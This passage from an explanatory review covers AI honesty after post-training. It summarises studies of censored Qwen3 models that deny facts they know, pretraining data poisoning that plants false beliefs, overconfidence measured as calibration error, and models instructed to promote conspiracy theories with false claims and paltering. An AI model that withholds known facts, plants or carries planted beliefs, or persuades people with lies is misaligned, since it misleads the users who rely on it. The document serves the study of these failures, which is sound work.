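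Post-training can also teach a model not to give an answer it knows. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models often deny or evade facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and used GPT-4.1 mini to produce more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. Another model checked the facts.

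One of the most effective ways to recover the facts was to drop the chat format. The researchers gave the model plain text to continue, without markers for a user's question and an assistant's reply, and it mentioned more true facts and refused less often. But the text also introduced a new speaker. It described an evasive reply from a "Chinese AI", explained that a more objective AI would answer differently, and ended with the first words of an answer from an "Unbiased AI". The model may have been responding to the new speaker as much as to the missing format, as the persona hypothesis would predict. When the researchers kept the chat format and had Qwen3 32B continue the user's message, it still produced mostly censored text.

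Fine-tuning on general honesty data adapted from Wang and colleagues' work also helped, even though the data had nothing to do with the censored subjects. Taken together, Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking's ten answers to each question gave 26 per cent of the facts before this training and 73 per cent after it. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, so part of the gain may come from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty. No method removed all the false answers.

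The models could often reject their own false answers. When asked to assess one of their answers as if another model had written it, they did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini. Many of the false answers were therefore failures of honesty rather than honest mistakes.

Casademunt and colleagues describe the models as trained to censor, but they did not test the base models. Official accounts of these subjects are also common in Chinese text, so the models may have learned some of the false answers in pretraining. The experiment still shows that a finished assistant can withhold facts that modest further training will bring back.

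### Planted beliefs after post-training

A falsehood that a model has absorbed is harder to remove. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false or arbitrary beliefs planted through pretraining data survive post-training. The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In 0.1 per cent of the text, an assistant compared pairs of things and always favoured the same one in each pair. Half of the 100 comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and half were factual, with the wrong answer always favoured.

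The researchers then fine-tuned the models on example dialogues and on people's preferences between answers. The planted beliefs survived both stages. On new wordings of the comparisons, the models favoured the planted answer more often than models pretrained on a clean corpus. A 7-billion-parameter model still generated the claim that Texas was smaller than California.

The planted text was written as conversations, which are closer to an assistant's eventual work than a sales page is, and this may have helped the beliefs last. There was also much more than a trace amount of it. If the researchers divided it evenly, each comparison had one or two million tokens, about the amount at which Slocum and colleagues' models began to believe a claim in fine-tuning. The post-training was general and presumably included nothing about the size of Texas, so the experiment shows that ordinary post-training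 leaves such beliefs in place, but not that a targeted correction would fail.

### More confidence than the model has

A model can also mislead by sounding too sure, and here post-training is often the cause. Researchers usually measure the problem as expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by the model's confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over groups b

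Here n_b is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. If a model is 90 per cent confident in every answer but gets about 60 per cent of them right, the error is about 0.30.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports such errors before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions. The figure rose from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo 12B. The base models made highly confident errors on at most 0.5 per cent of the questions. They made many other errors, but assigned those answers low probabilities. After post-training, the models often assigned invented answers a probability of 95 per cent or more.

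One reason is how developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks give no marks either for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with any chance p of being right then gains by guessing. If a wrong answer cost k marks, the expected score for guessing would be:

p − k · (1 − p)

Guessing would raise the expected score only when p is above k / (1 + k), or one half if a wrong answer loses one mark. Preference training can add to the problem because the models that score answers often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct, according to research summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Rewarding only correct answers doesn't prevent overconfidence either. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement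 learning on mathematics raised Qwen3 8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong.

Other forms of post-training can reverse this. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning lowered their calibration error to 0.034, compared with 0.135 for models that received more reinforcement learning instead.

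These figures mostly concern the probabilities that models assign to their answers, but a user reads only the words. Earlier studies found that the confidence post-trained models state in words is better calibrated than their probabilities, though still often too high. If post-training raises the probability itself, an assistant that sounds certain may be accurately reporting its new confidence, which would make it honest but badly calibrated. "Dishonest" is a better description when the wording is stronger than the probability supports, as when a model gives a claim a 60 per cent probability but calls it "clinically proven".

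### Persuasion with and without an accuracy instruction

Prompts can turn an assistant into a deliberate persuader. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The last column of the table gives the share of the model's checkable claims that an automatic fact-checker rated false when the model argued for the theory.

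| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1 |

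Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a theory as at countering it. Participants had no obvious way to tell the difference. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two thirds and left the arguments against the theories about as effective as before. GPT-4o could evidently identify false claims fairly well, since it dropped most of them when told to. Many of its earlier claims were therefore lies in Wang and colleagues' sense, though it was following instructions when it told them.

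In about 15 per cent of the conversations, GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those cases. Where it still argued for the theory, its effect on belief was 64 per cent of what it had been. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction in effect largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but their figures imply that weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it.

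Most of the model's claims were accurate, so the remaining effect seems to come largely from paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Instructions about individual claims can't easily prevent this.

A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, was largely accurate without an accuracy instruction. Although it was told to promote the theories and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against them in 62.5 per cent of conversations, and only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points on average. All four developers train on large amounts of web text, so the difference probably comes more from post-training than from the corpus, although the experiment can't separate the two.

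### What post-training can fix

Post-training can close much of the gap between what a model represents and what it answers. It did so for negated statements, for many of the withheld facts and in most of Wang and colleagues' settings. But it can also create that gap, as the censored models suggest, so settling honesty after pretraining doesn't guarantee an honest model. Developers also need examples that suit the judgment the model has to make, since Laubrock's correct labels for news made results worse on chat messages.

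Post-training can also correct overconfidence, though it often causes it. Selective use of true facts is harder to correct. A reward for accurate sentences doesn't penalize it, and a reward for an accurate overall impression requires a judge who already knows what the right impression is.

Training a model to be honest doesn't correct a falsehood it has already absorbed, because the training gives it no new information about the claim. Suppose a model has learned from the 900 sales pages and 100 trial reports to give the vendors' claim a probability of 0.9, and has no other way to judge it. Even a perfectly honest and careful assistant would then tell the user that compound X very probably improves memory. Developers could add the trial's result to the example dialogues during post-training, but that means changing the data one claim at a time, and they can't do it for falsehoods they haven't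 noticed.

An honest assistant might at least warn that most of what it learned about the compound came from people selling it. To do that, it needs some record of where the claim came from. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, probes could not recover which source had introduced a fact when the model answered a question about it. Labels in pretraining might preserve that record, and honesty training could then teach the assistant to mention the source.

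Nobody seems to have tried honesty training on models with planted beliefs. Researchers could plant the same falsehoods in two pretraining corpora, then add a minority of reliable documents that give the true version to one of them. If honesty training corrected only the model trained on those documents, it would be drawing out knowledge the model had gained in pretraining but not used. If it corrected neither model, a corpus that contains the truth would still need more reliable documents, or better labels, before post-training could help.
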